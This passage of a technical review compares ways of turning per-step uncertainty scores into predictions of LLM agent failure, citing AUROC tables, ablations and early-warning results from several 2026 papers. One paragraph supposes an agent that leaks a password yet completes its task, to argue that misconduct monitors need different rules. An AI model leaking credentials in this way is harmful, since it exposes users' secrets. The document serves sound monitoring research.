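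| Model | Domain | TRACER | Strongest of the four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Airline | 0.735 | 0.603 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shop | 0.673 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Telecoms | 0.691 | 0.651 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Airline | 0.725 | 0.666 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shop | 0.707 | 0.533 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Telecoms | 0.809 | 0.673 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Airline | 0.742 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Shop | 0.689 | 0.620 |
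| GPT-4.1 mini | Telecoms | 0.765 | 0.686 |

TRACER leads in all nine settings, by 0.04 to 0.20, but each figure is uncertain. If the 50 airline tasks gave one run each and half of those runs failed, an AUROC of 0.735 would have a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.87. For a domain with 114 tasks, the standard error would be just under 0.05. Tayebati and colleagues also set some runs aside for tuning, which leaves fewer for testing. With 25 airline runs, the standard error would be about 0.10.

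*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* reports bootstrap intervals for the same 50 airline tasks, which can be used to check these estimates. For a model that succeeded on about half of the tasks, the 95% intervals extend 0.12 to 0.17 on either side of the AUROC.

Nine wins out of nine are better evidence than any single result, but the nine tests aren't independent because all three models attempted the same tasks. TRACER also had five parameters fitted to labelled runs, and the paper describes no such fitting for the other measures.

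Some of the baseline results look odd. In eight of the nine settings, the AUROC of semantic entropy is 0.002 or 0.003 above the better of normalised entropy and self-reported confidence. Separately computed measures would rarely differ by such a consistent margin, and the paper doesn't explain it. GPT-4.1 mini's self-reported confidence has an AUROC of 0.290 on the airline tasks, so its confidence tended to be higher in the runs that failed. Reversing that score would give 0.710, not far below TRACER's 0.742.

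TRACER performs best with signals from both sides of the conversation. Its AUROC averages 0.726 over the nine settings, compared with 0.648 using only the agent's signals and 0.599 using only the user's. The user in these tests is another language model. A human customer's messages come without token probabilities, so a deployed version would lose the surprisal of those messages and might perform less well.

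### What TRACER's ablation compares

Tayebati and colleagues also tested four ways of combining the signals. Averaged over the nine settings, the AUROC was 0.726 for taking the largest signal, 0.702 for adding the signals, 0.685 for keeping them in separate weighted channels, and 0.644 for multiplying them.

Taking the largest signal came first in all nine settings, but its average lead over adding the signals is only 0.024, and almost half of that comes from one setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash on the airline tasks. In the other eight, the lead is between 0.004 and 0.030.

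Tayebati and colleagues conclude that brief, decisive spikes cause failures and that the result supports their focus on the tail. Neither conclusion follows, because the comparison applies only within a step. A large tool mismatch could be the strongest signal at every step of a run. Taking the largest signal at each step would then work well even though the risk was spread over the whole run.

The experiments in the February 2026 preprint don't compare the mean, the tail mean and the maximum across steps, and they don't vary k or w. The lay summary that Tayebati and colleagues provided for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, doesn't mention such a comparison either. The published results therefore support TRACER as a whole but don't show that its weighted sum improves on a simpler rule. Comparing these rules would take little computing.

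### The average and the tail mean on coding runs

Liang and colleagues did compare rules for combining scores across steps. They tested GRUET, which measures how much an agent's reasoning varies across repeated samples, on nine open-weight models. The larger models worked on two versions of SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real faults in software projects, and their runs typically lasted around 40 turns. The smaller models worked on three sets of shorter coding tasks from InterCode, with at most ten turns per run.

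There were 23 usable pairings of a model with a benchmark. The table averages their AUROCs.

| Turns averaged | SWE-bench, 8 pairings | InterCode, 15 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| First turn only | 0.567 | 0.711 |
| Last turn only | 0.588 | 0.647 |
| First quarter of the run | 0.654 | 0.704 |
| Last quarter of the run | 0.659 | 0.658 |
| Most uncertain quarter | 0.717 | 0.772 |
| All turns | 0.723 | 0.772 |

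The tail mean with k = 0.25 and the plain average perform about equally well. The tail mean does better in 13 pairings and the average in 10, and the typical bootstrap standard deviation of one AUROC is about 0.02. Both do much better than rules that use a fixed part of the run.

The tie in the 40-turn runs suggests that uncertainty was higher over a large part of the failed runs, which also fits the averaged curves described earlier. If two isolated spikes had caused most failures, the tail mean, which averages ten turns in these runs, should have had a clear advantage. Task difficulty is a likely reason for the higher uncertainty, as with the reasoning text discussed earlier. A score that is higher on hard tasks can achieve a better AUROC even if it never locates the mistake.

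Liang and colleagues didn't test the maximum as a separate rule, but their InterCode results come close to a test of it. Their tail mean averages the highest-scoring quarter of turns, rounded down, so it equals the maximum in runs of up to seven turns and the mean of the top two scores in runs of eight to ten. The InterCode results again show no difference between this tail mean and the average over all turns.

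Results differ widely between models, which the averages across models don't show. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on InterCode's Python tasks, the plain average scored 0.844 and the tail mean 0.745. For the 2-billion-parameter version on shell commands, the plain average scored 0.777 and the tail mean 0.848. The tail mean also scored higher for this smaller model on the other two InterCode benchmarks. However, the published averages for the Qwen family match those of the other two Qwen models alone, so they make the plain average look slightly better than it was.

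Both rules take a lot of compute here because GRUET resamples the agent's reasoning at every turn. With its default of 14 extra samples per turn, a 40-turn run requires 560. Scoring only the first turn requires 14, and Liang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable. Over all 23 pairings, however, first-turn scoring has an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.755 for the average over all turns.

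### One score, several rules, opposite conclusions

The choice of rule had a much larger effect in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, which tested five models on the τ²-bench domains and on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). One of its step scores is the probability the model gave to the whole text of its action, which is the product of the token probabilities. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, averaging this score over turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first turn gave 0.228.

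The two bootstrap intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An AUROC of 0.228 means that the model was usually more confident in its opening message when the run went on to fail. The score is still informative, since reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.772.

The 0.725 is probably due largely to the length of the agent's messages. Each added token can only lower the probability of the whole message, so a long message looks less certain than a short one. When the paper corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the average over turns falls from 0.725 to 0.34.

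The next table uses the length-corrected score and averages the AUROC over the five models. The minimum confidence corresponds to the maximum step risk.

| Tasks | First turn | Mean | Minimum confidence | Last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Airline | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Telecoms | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Shop | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The minimum beats the mean in 13 of the 20 pairings of model and task set, but that is a poor reason to prefer it, since both usually rank runs worse than chance on the airline and telecoms tasks. Across all the token-probability scores and rules in the paper's main comparison, 91 of 240 AUROCs are below 0.5, including 21 whose whole bootstrap interval is below 0.5.

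More elaborate weighting didn't help on τ²-bench. The best version of the paper's adaptation of SAUP, which weights steps by their situation, averaged 0.434, while the best single simple rule averaged 0.53. Choosing the best simple rule for each pairing after seeing the results gave only 0.62.

It worked better to ask the model once, at the end of its run, whether the run had succeeded. The probability it gave to "True" had an average AUROC of 0.64 over the 20 pairings, although the AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. This method needs no aggregation because the model reads the whole transcript before answering.

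If token probabilities are a weak signal on τ²-bench under every rule for combining step scores, as these results suggest, then TRACER's lead probably comes mostly from its repetition and mismatch signals. This inference is tentative because the two papers used different models.

### When the last step does best

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best rule used only the final step. The agents answered hard research questions by searching the web and reading pages. Five open-weight models each attempted 646 questions from three benchmarks eight times, for nearly 26,000 runs. Runs averaged 14 to 32 steps, depending on the benchmark, with a limit of 80 tool calls.

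The agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers also recorded token measures such as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the 15 model-benchmark pairs.

| Rule | Stated confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Mean of last three steps | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Mean of last five steps | 0.78 | 0.62 |
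| Highest value in the run | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Lowest value in the run | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Mean of all steps | 0.71 | 0.58 |

For stated confidence, the last step was best in 13 of the 15 pairings, and the mean of the last three steps was best in the other two. The paper's headline figure for the last step is slightly higher, at 0.85. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study of household tasks in which final-step confidence scored 0.913 and average confidence scored 0.783.

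It is less clear how the maximum step risk did, because the paper doesn't specify whether its "maximum" is the highest confidence or the highest uncertainty (100 minus confidence). The highest confidence seems more likely, since successful runs tend to end confidently and the result for the "maximum" is close to that of the last step. The maximum step risk would then correspond to the lowest stated confidence, which has an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below that of the mean. Under either reading, the maximum step risk does worse than the last step.

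Perplexity allows a more direct comparison because a higher value always means more uncertainty. Its maximum scores 0.67 and its mean scores 0.58. Nearly all of this difference comes from two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which average 0.61 with the maximum and 0.41 with the mean. The other three models average 0.70 with the maximum and 0.69 with the mean.

Run length may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek's failed runs on BrowseComp, one of the research benchmarks, tended to have both a higher maximum perplexity (AUROC 0.742) and a lower minimum (0.307). Longer runs have more chances to produce both extremes. If failed runs were two and a half times as long as successful ones, the AUROC would be 0.71 for the maximum and 0.29 for the minimum even if perplexity were pure noise. Li and colleagues don't report how well the number of steps alone predicts failure, so their results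 don't rule this out.

Li and colleagues argue that earlier steps are weaker predictors because of path switching, where an agent abandons one line of search for another. For example, an agent might search for a headmaster who became an ambassador, give up, and search for a Nobel laureate's school instead. Its uncertainty during the first search is then of little use for judging the final answer. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one detected switch, and the average was 8.5 per run.

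They tested this explanation by comparing steps before and after the last switch. For one model on BrowseComp, they grouped questions by difficulty. On the hard ones, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.490 just before the last switch to 0.742 five steps after it. It also rose in the two easier groups, from 0.539 to 0.821 and from 0.567 to 0.766, so differences in difficulty alone can't explain the pattern. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence. This may explain the rise, and the comparison doesn't separate it from the effect of the switch. The comparison also requires identifying the last switch, which a monitor can't do during a run.

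### The meaning of a step score

Process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, often in mathematics, help to explain why the best rule for combining step scores differs so much between studies. Some estimate whether a step is correct, while others forecast whether the whole solution will end in the right answer. The two kinds of score have to be combined differently, even though both may be numbers between 0 and 1.

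Suppose a score gives the probability that each step is correct, assuming all the earlier ones were. For three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.95, the probability that the whole solution is correct is their product:

0.95 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.36

The minimum, 0.40, is close to this because one step is much weaker than the others. The last score, 0.95, would hide that weak step. In terms of risk, the minimum corresponds to the maximum step risk and the product to noisy-or. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each probability already accounts for the earlier steps.

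Suppose the scores forecast final success and are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.90, because the agent ran into trouble at the second step and then recovered. Multiplying them gives 0.16, which has no useful meaning because all three estimate the same event. The last forecast is the one to use. If it is accurate given everything in the run so far, it already includes the information behind the earlier forecasts, so they can't improve on it.

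The end-of-run question in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* is a forecast of this second kind, made when all the evidence is available. The scores in *Last Step Matters* are harder to classify. With the main prompt, the agent rates how likely the step is to retrieve relevant information, which concerns the step itself. With two other prompts, it rates whether the current path will lead to the correct answer. Li and colleagues tested all three prompts with one model on two benchmarks, and for each prompt the signal was weak early and improved sharply at the end. The agent's final rating probably reflects its confidence that it has found the answer, however the question is worded.

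Surprisal fits neither category because it measures how predictable the text was. That gives a designer no general reason to multiply the values, average them or keep only the last one, so the designer has to test these rules on labelled runs.

A single confidence score can also mix different kinds of doubt. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asks the agent at each step to score its confidence that the action will help and, separately, its uncertainty about what the user wants. That uncertainty might be high if the user asks for a shirt without giving a size or colour.

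The agent asks the user for clarification as soon as the second score reaches a threshold, so this is an alarm on the maximum. The maximum suits this task because one missing detail can justify a question, however clear the other steps seem. Matsnev tested the method with five models on household tasks, half of which were deliberately incomplete. The F1 score for asking at the right times, which balances missed and unnecessary questions, was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maximum, since the scores themselves also changed.

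TRACER, GRUET, *Last Step Matters* and *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* all predict whether the agent completed its task, so an agent that leaks a password and then completes the task counts as a success. A misconduct monitor needs to catch the leak regardless of what the agent does later, so the last-step rule's success on research questions is no reason to use it for detecting misconduct.

### Early warnings: two conflicting results

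Tayebati and colleagues report that TRACER detects most failures early, but Li and colleagues find that none of their measures is much use until the end of a run. The table shows both results.

| | TRACER | *Last Step Matters* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Customer service | Web research |
| Step score | Surprisal, repetition and mismatches | Stated confidence and token measures |
| Published early result | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 68% to 97% of failures flagged in the first fifth of the run | Average AUROC no higher than 0.60 halfway through |
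| Runs counted | Failed runs only | Failed and successful runs |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER flagged 68.0% of failed airline runs, 97.3% of failed shop runs and 97.4% of failed telecoms runs before they were one-fifth complete. Semantic entropy, the best of the other measures, flagged 56.0%, 66.2% and 82.1%. TRACER's median alarm for the two Gemini models typically came between 3.3% and 12.5% of the way through a run.

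These figures don't include a false-alarm rate, which could be high. TRACER's AUROC on the shop tasks with this model was only 0.673. If the scores of failed and successful runs were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that caught 97.3% of failures would also flag about 90% of successes. It would be surprising if the early score separated failed runs from successful ones better than the complete score does.

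The results of Li and colleagues show how this can happen. Halfway through a run, an alarm that fired when stated confidence was below 90% caught 96% of failures. On average, 62 of every 100 runs failed, so the alarm caught about 60 of them. But only 64% of the runs it flagged were failures, so it flagged about 93 runs, including about 33 of the 38 that succeeded. This alarm would look excellent if counted the way Tayebati and colleagues count. At the end of the run, the same threshold caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged were failures.

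TRACER's way of combining step scores may also make early alarms more likely because a fractional tail mean, as shown earlier, can easily cross a threshold chosen for complete runs while a run is still short. The published detection rates don't separate these alarms from real early warnings.

The tasks could also account for some of the disagreement. A research agent can usually abandon a bad search without lasting harm. An agent that changes a customer's booking or overwrites a file may be unable to undo it, so early trouble should be more informative about the outcome. Li and colleagues tested this on 89 command-line tasks from TerminalBench 2.0. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence halfway through a run.

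| Model | Research questions | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.585 | 0.781 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.655 |

Early prediction seems to be easier when actions have lasting effects, although the sets of tasks also differ in other ways. Half of the command-line runs contained a detected path switch, compared with 87% on BrowseComp. GRUET's results on SWE-bench give weaker support for this, with an AUROC of 0.654 from the first quarter of the run.

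An agent's behaviour may reveal trouble before its stated confidence does. Li and colleagues used a second model, GLM-5.1, to check unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1's assessment had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.806 for GLM-5.1's assessment. TRACER's repetition signal measures similar behaviour, so some of its early alarms may well be genuine.

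Stated confidence is also hard to use with a fixed threshold because agents overrate their chances. Lin and colleagues found overconfidence late in runs. Li and colleagues found that it was already severe halfway through their research runs, when average confidence was 77% but only 31% of runs went on to succeed. Average confidence fell to 65% by the end, so a threshold chosen for finished runs may be wrong for unfinished ones.

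Li and colleagues also compared two ways of responding to low confidence. One makes the agent stop and replan whenever its confidence drops during a run. The other lets the run finish and, if final confidence is low, starts again with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models and on all three research benchmarks. Waiting until the end is acceptable when a failed run wastes only time and computing, but if the agent can delete files or send money, the risk has to be flagged before it acts.
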